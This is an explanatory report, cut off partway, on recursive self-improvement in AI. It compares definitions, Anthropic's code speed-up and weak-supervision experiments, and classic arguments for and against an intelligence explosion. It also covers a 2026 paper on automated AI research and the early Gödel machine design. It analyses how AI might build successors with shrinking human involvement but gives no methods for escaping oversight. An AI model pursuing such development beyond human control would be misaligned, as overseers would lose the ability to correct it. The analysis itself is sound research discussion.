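# Methods for analysing recursive self-improvement in AI and what each establishes

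## What recursive self-improvement means and how it is studied

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described an early version of the idea in 1965. It is now a practical matter because AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for later ones. Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback is and where it leads, and a fair part of their disagreement is about what the term means.

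A *successor* is the next system or program version that a system builds, rewrites itself into or helps to train. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion or to a modest speed-up that soon levels off.

### How the loop works

Building a leading AI model takes engineering (writing code, setting up machines, overseeing the training run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's model, Claude, is used to work on both.

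Anthropic runs the same engineering test on every model it releases. It asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. If a comparable gain carries over to a full-size training run, the company can train its next model more cheaply or try more ideas on the same chips.

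On the research side, the company gave an open problem in AI safety to a group of Claude agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools and act towards a goal. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

AI can also help improve itself through training data and tools. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that, at the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck said the model foreshadowed a loop in which one model helps generate the training data for the next. The same article mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that improves algorithms, including those that train the models it runs on. An agent can also edit its own *harness*, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define in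 *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* as everything around a model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tool definitions, memory and control code.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) by whether improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and says that a growing share of AI in the work does not demonstrate this. For example, a faster training script that produces a model better at writing poetry, but no better at writing training scripts, is an improvement but not a recursive one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. A system shows "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or makes more progress with the same resources and information. RSI in that paper's sense requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems, so no single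 generation could establish it.

### Three definitions and one set of facts

Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, have sorted the going definitions into three.

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement counts any feedback from model capabilities to model improvements. METR's researchers list Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among the people who use the term this way. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses an equally broad definition, ranging from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. The drawback is that such definitions cover nearly everything. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

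Other writers reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce *super-exponential growth*, which eventually overtakes every exponential. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If successive doublings instead take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), growth is super-exponential, but the quantity remains finite at every date. If they take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. This is *singular growth*, and no physical system could sustain it for the full 24 months. METR's researchers count Nathan Lambert among the writers who require super-exponential growth. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He grants that today's models perform self-improvement but denies that it amounts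 to RSI, because he expects friction to erode the gains as more parallel agents duplicate each other's work and people still have to decide how to allocate computing power.

Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as requiring an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Some definitions are looser. Fortune (2026), for example, describes a next generation built "with little human intervention", but does not specify how little.

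Neither full autonomy nor super-exponential growth implies the other. A system might build its successor without human help but take longer than a human team would have. Each doubling might also come faster than the last at a company where researchers still choose every problem.

Whether the same facts count as recursive self-improvement (RSI) therefore depends on the definition. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this process recursive self-improvement. A month later, Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, but said of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." Progress had not reversed between the two reports. Anthropic had RSI in both months under the any-feedback definition, but in neither under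 the full-autonomy definition, because humans still set the direction of research. These facts don't show whether Anthropic met the super-exponential definition, because a share of code doesn't measure a growth rate.

OpenAI's position can be read in the same two ways. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of RSI in current systems, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that humans there still set priorities, assess results and decide on deployment. Clark has also used the term in more than one sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions since 1965, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies get a compounding speed-up in productivity.

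Cunningham and colleagues respond by giving up RSI as a technical term. They separate *R&D automatability*, the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, from *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI is enough to speed up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, since good ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. (They also keep "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is singular growth, and much narrower than ordinary usage.)

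Their distinctions are useful, but the old term is too well established to avoid. From here on, this report uses RSI to mean any feedback in which AI capability raises the rate at which AI capability improves, however strong the feedback is and however much of the work humans do. This definition doesn't imply autonomy or runaway growth, and a claim of either needs its own evidence.

### Which self?

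The phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests a single program that rewrites itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" is. The Anthropic examples show why one might ask. Claude Mythos Preview was a new model that Anthropic trained, rather than Claude Opus 4 after rewriting itself, and both people and older models had worked on the code.

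Salvaggio objects to more than the term. Each automated step relies on a signal that stands in for human judgment, and he argues that current models cannot generate equally good signals for every layer of their own construction. Tests provide a good signal for code, but the signal for choosing a research problem is poor. He cites an experiment in which agents given research questions from unpublished papers managed the engineering but kept going when an approach had plainly failed. He adds that many copies of one model lack the variety that useful recursion needs, and tend to converge on the same tasks.

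This objection is correct about the word, as several people who use the term concede, but feedback can occur without a persisting individual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for RSI that runs through a distributed arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and Forethought's definition covers building an entirely new system.

The objection is stronger against claims of *autonomous* improvement. If what improves is a laboratory including its staff, evidence that the laboratory is speeding up does not show that the models could continue without people. This is presumably why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires anyone who speaks of autonomous RSI to specify how much humans are involved and where. Salvaggio's evidence comes from present models, so it cannot settle whether later ones will share the weakness.

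### Four things that may improve

"Improvement" hides as much as "self" does. At least four different things can get better:

- Program code, such as a training script or an agent's harness. Anyone with access can read the change and undo it.
- Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.
- Research efficiency, meaning how much progress a given amount of research effort yields, whether the effort comes from people or machines.
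- Measured capability, a score on some yardstick. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time.

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, add the evaluator to the things a system may improve. This report calls the evaluator a *verifier*, meaning whatever checks or scores a model's outputs before they go into training, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. The survey mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a verifier with a fixed, external standard, from the open-ended kind, in which the system also changes that standard. Nearly all the papers they found study the bounded kind, though outsiders can see only the work that leading companies publish.

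A result about one of these things applies to another only if an argument links them. For example, the 52-fold figure from Anthropic's speed-up test concerns program code. Favaro and Clark warn against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, because its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had.

Even a real gain in one component may do little for the whole. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes whose compute costs add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If each process uses 50 units of compute and AI makes the second a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further work on the second process can save at most the remaining half unit, so progress stalls unless AI begins to help with the first.

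Lambert points out that training can keep lowering a model's test loss (its average error on data it has not seen) without people finding the model more productive. A field can also progress faster because more contributors work in parallel, even as each unit of effort yields less than before. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by Bloom and others, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell in many industries. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a "narrow" capability for improving algorithms from a "broad" capability for economically valuable work. In their model, the narrow capability can accelerate while the broad one does not.

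### The methods and the conclusions they can yield

The oldest method is to argue from general premises about intelligence and design that improvement would lead to further improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a mathematical model of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It does this using a proof system, which is a set of axioms and inference rules from which a program can derive theorems, including theorems about its own code. Logicians have asked whether a system could prove that its successor is trustworthy, and found a difficulty called the *Löbian obstacle*. By Löb's theorem, a system cannot prove in general that whatever its own proof system proves is true. Experimenters have let coding agents rewrite their own code without requiring proof, keeping the versions that do well on tests.

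Other experiments train each generation of models on data from earlier ones to test for *model collapse*, a loss of variety and accuracy. In self-training with selection, a verifier filters the model's outputs before the next round of training. Growth equations represent capability as one number whose rate of increase depends on its current level, and researchers use them to find the threshold at which growth runs away. Other theorems use information theory and self-reference to derive conditions for continued improvement. Economists fit models of research to data on effort and progress. Finally, some studies directly measure how much work AI models do inside AI companies and how much faster research goes as a result.

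These methods yield different kinds of conclusion, and much confusion comes from taking one kind for another.

The weakest conclusion is that an outcome is possible. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that individual companies achieve efficiency improvements of about 400% a year, and considers how automated researchers might change that figure. A tenfold workforce might raise it to 4,000%, or automation might only double it or raise it by a fifth, to 480%. All of these outcomes are coherent, and the exercise gives no grounds for choosing between them.

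A conditional is a claim about what follows if certain premises hold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration occurs if a one-unit rise in AI model capability, on an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. One can accept this derivation and still doubt that its premises hold for any real company.

An impossibility result shows that something cannot be done if certain assumptions hold. Löb's theorem, for example, applies to every proof system that meets its assumptions, so a designer can avoid it only by giving up one of them. Failed experiments can look similar but are much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues discuss an influential finding by Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That finding was limited to the models and tasks tested,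 and later work found that unaided self-correction still has some value when the model is checking explicit constraints.

Positive experiments also establish a result only in the setting tested. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, the score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the AI agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

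A measured rate of progress describes a past period. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, where it previously doubled every seven. More computing power, more staff and help from AI could each shorten the doubling time, so the figure does not identify a cause. Extending the trend into 2027 is a forecast, and so is Clark's estimate, reported by Axios, of an over 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. An estimate like Clark's is hard to refute even afterwards, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen two times in five.

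Published claims often mix these kinds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 15% threshold with a rough estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They derive this estimate from reported *uplift*, which is how many times as much an engineer produces with AI help as without it. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating depends on both numbers and shares their weaknesses. They add that the actual figure has been rising.

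Four questions help distinguish the kinds of self-improvement, whatever the method. What improves? What does the method assume? What follows, and has anyone proved it, measured it or only extrapolated it? What observation would count against it? In Anthropic's speed-up test, program code improves. The test assumes that the correctness checks catch any rewrite that breaks the training, and that every model starts from the same code. The measurements show that newer Claude models are far better than older ones at this one kind of optimisation. The finding would look much less general if the newer models lost their lead on training code that human experts had already tuned.

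## Arguments from general premises

The oldest case for an intelligence explosion uses no data about AI systems. It starts from general claims about intelligence and design, and derives what would follow from them. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version from which most later writers start. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
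2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows if humans designed the machine, which Good assumes. The machine is then no better than the best one humans can design. Because it is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine better than itself, provided that better designs exist.

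Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Good's definition compares the machine with humans, so it supports only one round of improvement. For a second round, the new machine must also be a better designer than the machine that made it, which the definition does not guarantee. Good does not state this assumption or the further assumption that the gains do not shrink.

Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable than itself, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, capability rises by only about 21%. If every successor is instead 10% more capable than its designer, capability passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. The speed of improvement also depends on how long each generation takes. If the first of those 49 generations took a month and each later one took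 twice as long as the one before, the last would take more than 20 trillion years.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied most of the missing steps. Chalmers, a philosopher, distinguishes three levels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

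1. AI will exist (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So AI++ will exist (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a ban.

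Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it faster. A critic could deny that the brain is a machine, or argue that evolution needed enormous luck to produce human intelligence.

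The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain simulation is not clearly extendible, because a more accurate simulation gives a more faithful copy, not a smarter one. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Even with an extendible method, the premise would fail if humans were already near the limit of possible intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently stopped there.

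The third premise restates Good's argument, and Chalmers makes its hidden assumption explicit. This assumption, his *proportionality thesis*, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers (AI₀) build the first machine more intelligent than themselves (AI₁), and it is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are. By the thesis, the best system AI₁ can design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best AI₀ could design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ.

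The derivation is valid, so the conclusion depends on the thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But the thesis concerns a chain in which each product designs the next, and this example covers only one step, in which the computer was not a better designer than Turing.

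Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He also shows that his argument needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The objection that growth must stop somewhere therefore does not refute the argument.

A subtler difficulty is that returns can diminish on one scale of intelligence but not on another. Systems that score 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on one scale score 2, 3 and 4 on its logarithm, so the gains are tenfold each time on the first scale but 50% and then 33% on the second. Any claim about whether returns diminish therefore requires choosing a scale and defending the choice. Chalmers restricts the argument to scales that match ordinary judgments of intelligence, and then offers a version that does not use the concept of intelligence.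 It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first, such as skill at science. This version leaves open how closely the two rise together, and the same question arises for the "narrow" and "broad" capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish.

Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters" and lists resource limits among the defeaters, though he grants that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry. On this reading, his conclusion could be true even if AI progress stalled for lack of chips. Much of the present dispute is about such shortages, which the qualifier sets aside.

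A journal later published 26 contributions on the paper, as Chalmers notes in his reply. None of them focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expressed the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled design effort applied to improving the system, by people or by the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort needed for each further unit of intelligence the system gains.

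Suppose the system now does all the design work, so optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. Intelligence starts at 1 and recalcitrance at 10, with time measured in years. The system's intelligence therefore initially grows at 10% a year, however recalcitrance changes later.

If recalcitrance stays at 10, then dI/dt = I/10 and intelligence grows exponentially, as I = e^(t/10), doubling about every seven years. If recalcitrance falls as 10/I, then dI/dt = I²/10 and I = 1/(1 − t/10). This growth is singular, and intelligence becomes infinite at year 10. If recalcitrance rises as 10I², then dI/dt = 1/(10I) and I = √(1 + t/5), so growth keeps slowing.

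| Recalcitrance | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (10I²) | 1.095 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| Constant (10) | 1.105 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| Falling (10/I) | 1.111 | 2.00 | 10.0 | no value |

The choice of recalcitrance decides the answer. The first column is also a warning about early data. After a year the three systems differ by less than 2%, and few measurements of AI capability are precise enough to tell them apart. (A later section treats the general condition for runaway growth.)

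The equation also fits any history, because the recalcitrance of a past period is calculated by dividing the effort by the improvement it brought. A forecast requires an independent reason to expect a certain recalcitrance at levels no system has yet reached. Bostrom gives reasons to expect it to be low, such as spare hardware and written knowledge that a capable enough system could suddenly exploit, but the equation doesn't make these reasons more plausible.

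### Yudkowsky and the evidence of evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He calls this the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and looks for evidence about it in the history of intelligence.

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows when *k* is above 1. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had reached 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of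 a second. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, but the example separates the return on each cycle from the time a cycle takes.

He then sketches three positions. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. For example, suppose work w yields only log(w) of improvement, using natural logarithms, and the system starts with w = 100. If it adds each improvement to the original 100 and tries again, the successive improvements are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, with almost no change after that. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If k is far above 1 and the cycles are short, the result is an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky expects.

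His main evidence is the fossil record. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were far harder to achieve than the last. Natural selection applied roughly steady pressure from outside, and intelligence rose at least in proportion. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance was constant or falling. If the pressure comes instead from the system's own intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, as in the table, and falling recalcitrance gives faster growth.

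Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of species "incredibly oversimplified", and several of the weaknesses he lists are serious. Selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period, so later gains may have required more selection than earlier ones even if they took the same amount of time. Evolution almost certainly faced different difficulties from those engineers face. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so evolving intelligence may be harder than it looks to them. The evolutionary record also stops at humans, while the argument is about intelligence beyond the human level.

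On the last point, he replies that nobody knows of a reason why the difficulty would rise sharply just above the human level. He adds that human minds are poorly designed in many ways. For example, most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is decent evidence that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how much research it would take to build them.

He also argues from human history. People developed agriculture, science and computers, and compounded the gains from each, without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so a system that can also improve its own hardware and algorithms should grow faster. But some of his cases suggest diminishing returns. In chess, playing strength rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially, and he suspects that many sciences now make roughly constant progress from exponentially growing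 investment. Better algorithms are a partial exception in chess, since a later program outplayed IBM's Deep Blue with about a fifth of the computing speed.

Yudkowsky thinks these cases are compatible because they describe different kinds of investment, and he proposes building causal models that fit all of them. This part of the paper has aged well because it treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

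Yudkowsky also predicted that any particular self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into a fast explosion, with only a narrow range of cases in between. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code while people still direct the research, does not refute this prediction, even though it looks like a wide middle ground. The people count as outside help, and Yudkowsky did not say how to classify a loop that needs less of it every month.

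### Hanson's objection: many small, shared innovations

In a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations, most of which spread to others. On this view, a self-improving system is one contributor among many and gains more from others' discoveries than from its own. Hanson therefore rejected the idea of a single system getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

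Yudkowsky summarises Hanson's position as a k slightly above 1, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and the people behind that growth were also intelligent agents who reinvested what they gained. There is no obvious reason for the pattern to change when the work moves from brains to chips. Hanson still expects fast change, and has forecast a world economy that doubles every month to every year. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether one project could outgrow all the others combined.

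Yudkowsky's main reply is that all past growth came from brains of essentially the same design, so a trend fitted to that growth may not hold when the design changes. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would keep its old pace once machines had a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of such machines. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect, because the trend depends on how capable the researchers are.

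Yudkowsky also objects that people who argue from historical precedent choose different precedents. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses earlier jumps in economic growth such as agriculture, and one online commenter used prophecies of a new world, all of which have failed. Yudkowsky had also complained that Hanson's growth model left out minds smarter than humans. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors, so omitting one does not mean thinking it negligible. He also regarded Yudkowsky's claims about such minds as speculation without data.

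Yudkowsky is right that a change of mechanism can break a trend, but that alone does not show in which direction it will break. He has to rely on the evolutionary evidence for that. Hanson's objection depends at least as much on how quickly discoveries spread as on how large they are, because one company's machines might produce thousands of small innovations that the company keeps secret.

### Thorstad's objection: implausible growth

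In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of it do not overcome the case for scepticism. Three of his reasons apply to the premises above.

The first premise is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries early, and later ones take more work. If this holds for AI, recalcitrance rises and the proportionality thesis is false. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this premise and still expect acceleration, because automation also increases the number of researchers. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and economists have tried to estimate this from research data.

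Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. Speeding up one part of the work soon stops helping if another part stays slow, as in the two-process example of Cunningham and colleagues. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) applies this argument to experiments. In its simulation, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time to find useful ones. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. Each test takes a fixed time, so an agent with a probability of 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with 0.1. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were about a hundred times faster.

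Luuk's model has a ceiling because he assumes that no agent can score above 1 and that a smarter agent cannot invent a quicker or more informative test, though good scientists invent such tests. He accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is digital, although training a leading model still takes months.

The third reason is that physical limits prevent any process from growing without end. Chalmers agrees, but replies that human thought is probably nowhere near those limits. Physical limits rule out singular growth but allow a large, finite rise.

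Thorstad is also disputing a strong claim, that self-improving agents will *quickly* become *orders of magnitude* more intelligent than the average human. His objections apply most strongly to Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which by definition lasts minutes, hours or days, and less strongly to the claim that a few years of AI progress might happen in months.

### The argument in September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, defend a claim of this weaker kind. Their paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. By an intelligence explosion they mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and they concentrate on one that comes from better software alone. Their argument has this form:

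1. As AI systems get better at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce.
2. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.
3. Several frictions work against this loop, but may not be strong enough to stop it.
4. So automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

Their argument requires AI that can replace expert researchers at a running cost close to that of present systems, whereas Good's requires an ultraintelligent machine to start the process. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in what would be a human working day. Dividing the two figures gives a workforce of 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. The calculation uses all the computing power on which OpenAI runs its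 models, including what now serves its customers.

One argument that a large workforce of AI researchers would matter is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is plausible, but it does not follow that ten times as many would speed up progress by much. If a shortage of chips for experiments were already limiting progress, losing researchers could still slow it a lot, while adding them might barely speed it up.

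So the third premise matters most, and the paper is candid about how thin the evidence is. It discusses these frictions:

- Diminishing returns. The authors rely on estimates of the returns to research effort (r), which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three the range of uncertainty extends below 1.
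- Computing power and data. If the experiments needed for progress must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Nobody knows whether they must. Training data may also run short in fields where checking an answer is slow or costly.
- Tasks that resist automation. The evidence here is a theoretical model, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the obstacle. The authors have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.
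- Processes that take time. Training runs can last three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow the loop.

The paper calculates from the estimates of r that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In its model, software efficiency first takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. The calculation is correct, but it ignores limits on computing power and data. The ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, a small fraction of the time a training run takes now. If the doublings continued forever, they would take about 19 months in total, so the model reaches the tenfold speed-up shortly before it predicts infinite progress. The paper acknowledges that such models break down in the limit. It also suggests ways around long training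 runs, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but does not establish how much these would help.

The figure also affects Hanson's objection. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate. Sharing would then do much less to keep competitors level, unless it also sped up.

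The authors conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. The evidence supports this as a claim that an explosion is possible. They accept that gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### What expert agreement adds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

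These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 86% of them did not take part. They recruited through papers on recursive self-improvement, workshops on related subjects, and personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample leans heavily towards people already interested in the question. Field and colleagues say that the sample was not random and claim no consensus. One author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers.

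People can also be concerned about a risk without predicting that it will happen. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people both expressed such doubts and ranked the risk among the most urgent. The most common constraint was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

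Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched unreleased systems improve, and one former employee recalled that earlier arguments for a slowdown had turned out to be false. This experience is evidence about how far automation has come. But people who already expect automated research are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics described the opposite pressure, since a researcher who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot.

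Agreement is strong evidence when people reach it independently, but these researchers have mostly read the same arguments, and participants said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. The names on the September paper add little evidence, because people sign such a paper when they already agree with it. The experts can add information about particular premises. For example, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. If they are right, discoveries will spread less freely than Hanson assumed.

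### The premises left to check

Put together, these arguments establish a conditional. An intelligence explosion with wide effects will follow, unless people prevent it, if all of these hold:

1. AI systems can do the work on which AI progress depends, including the choice of what to try.
2. Each successor is better at AI research than the system that helped to build it.
3. The gains shrink slowly enough, over enough generations, to add up to a large rise.
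4. Computing power, data and generation time do not hold back the loop.
5. Skill at AI research brings with it the other abilities that people care about.

The first premise is the easiest to check, because companies can record which tasks people still have to do. The third and fourth are harder because they concern systems that do not exist yet, and the table for Bostrom's equation shows that a runaway process and a fading one can look similar at the start. Reasoning from the definition of intelligence cannot settle any of the five premises.

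The conditional also contains no rates or dates. When its defenders gave dates, they took them from elsewhere, often from trends in hardware. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later gave up. Both forecasts were wrong, but their failure doesn't count against any of the five premises.

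## Programs that rewrite themselves only after a proof: the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after a proof, in an attempt to guarantee that every successor is an improvement. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that these machines formalise, "in a certain sense", Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion.

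### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with unusual software. It runs for a lifetime of T steps, receives inputs (some of which count as rewards) and produces outputs, such as control signals for a robot. Its utility at time t is the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], given the present state of the machine and its environment

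The designer can choose another utility function, such as reward in the worst case, as long as it has a formal definition.

The initial software has two parts. The *solver* is any program that earns some reward, however inefficiently. The *proof searcher* looks for a change to the software together with a proof that the change is worth making. The change may affect any part of the software, including the proof searcher. In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a colleague of Schmidhuber's, adds a scheduler that divides computing time between the two parts. The proof searcher can rewrite the scheduler as well.

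Proofs start from axioms stored in the software. The axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
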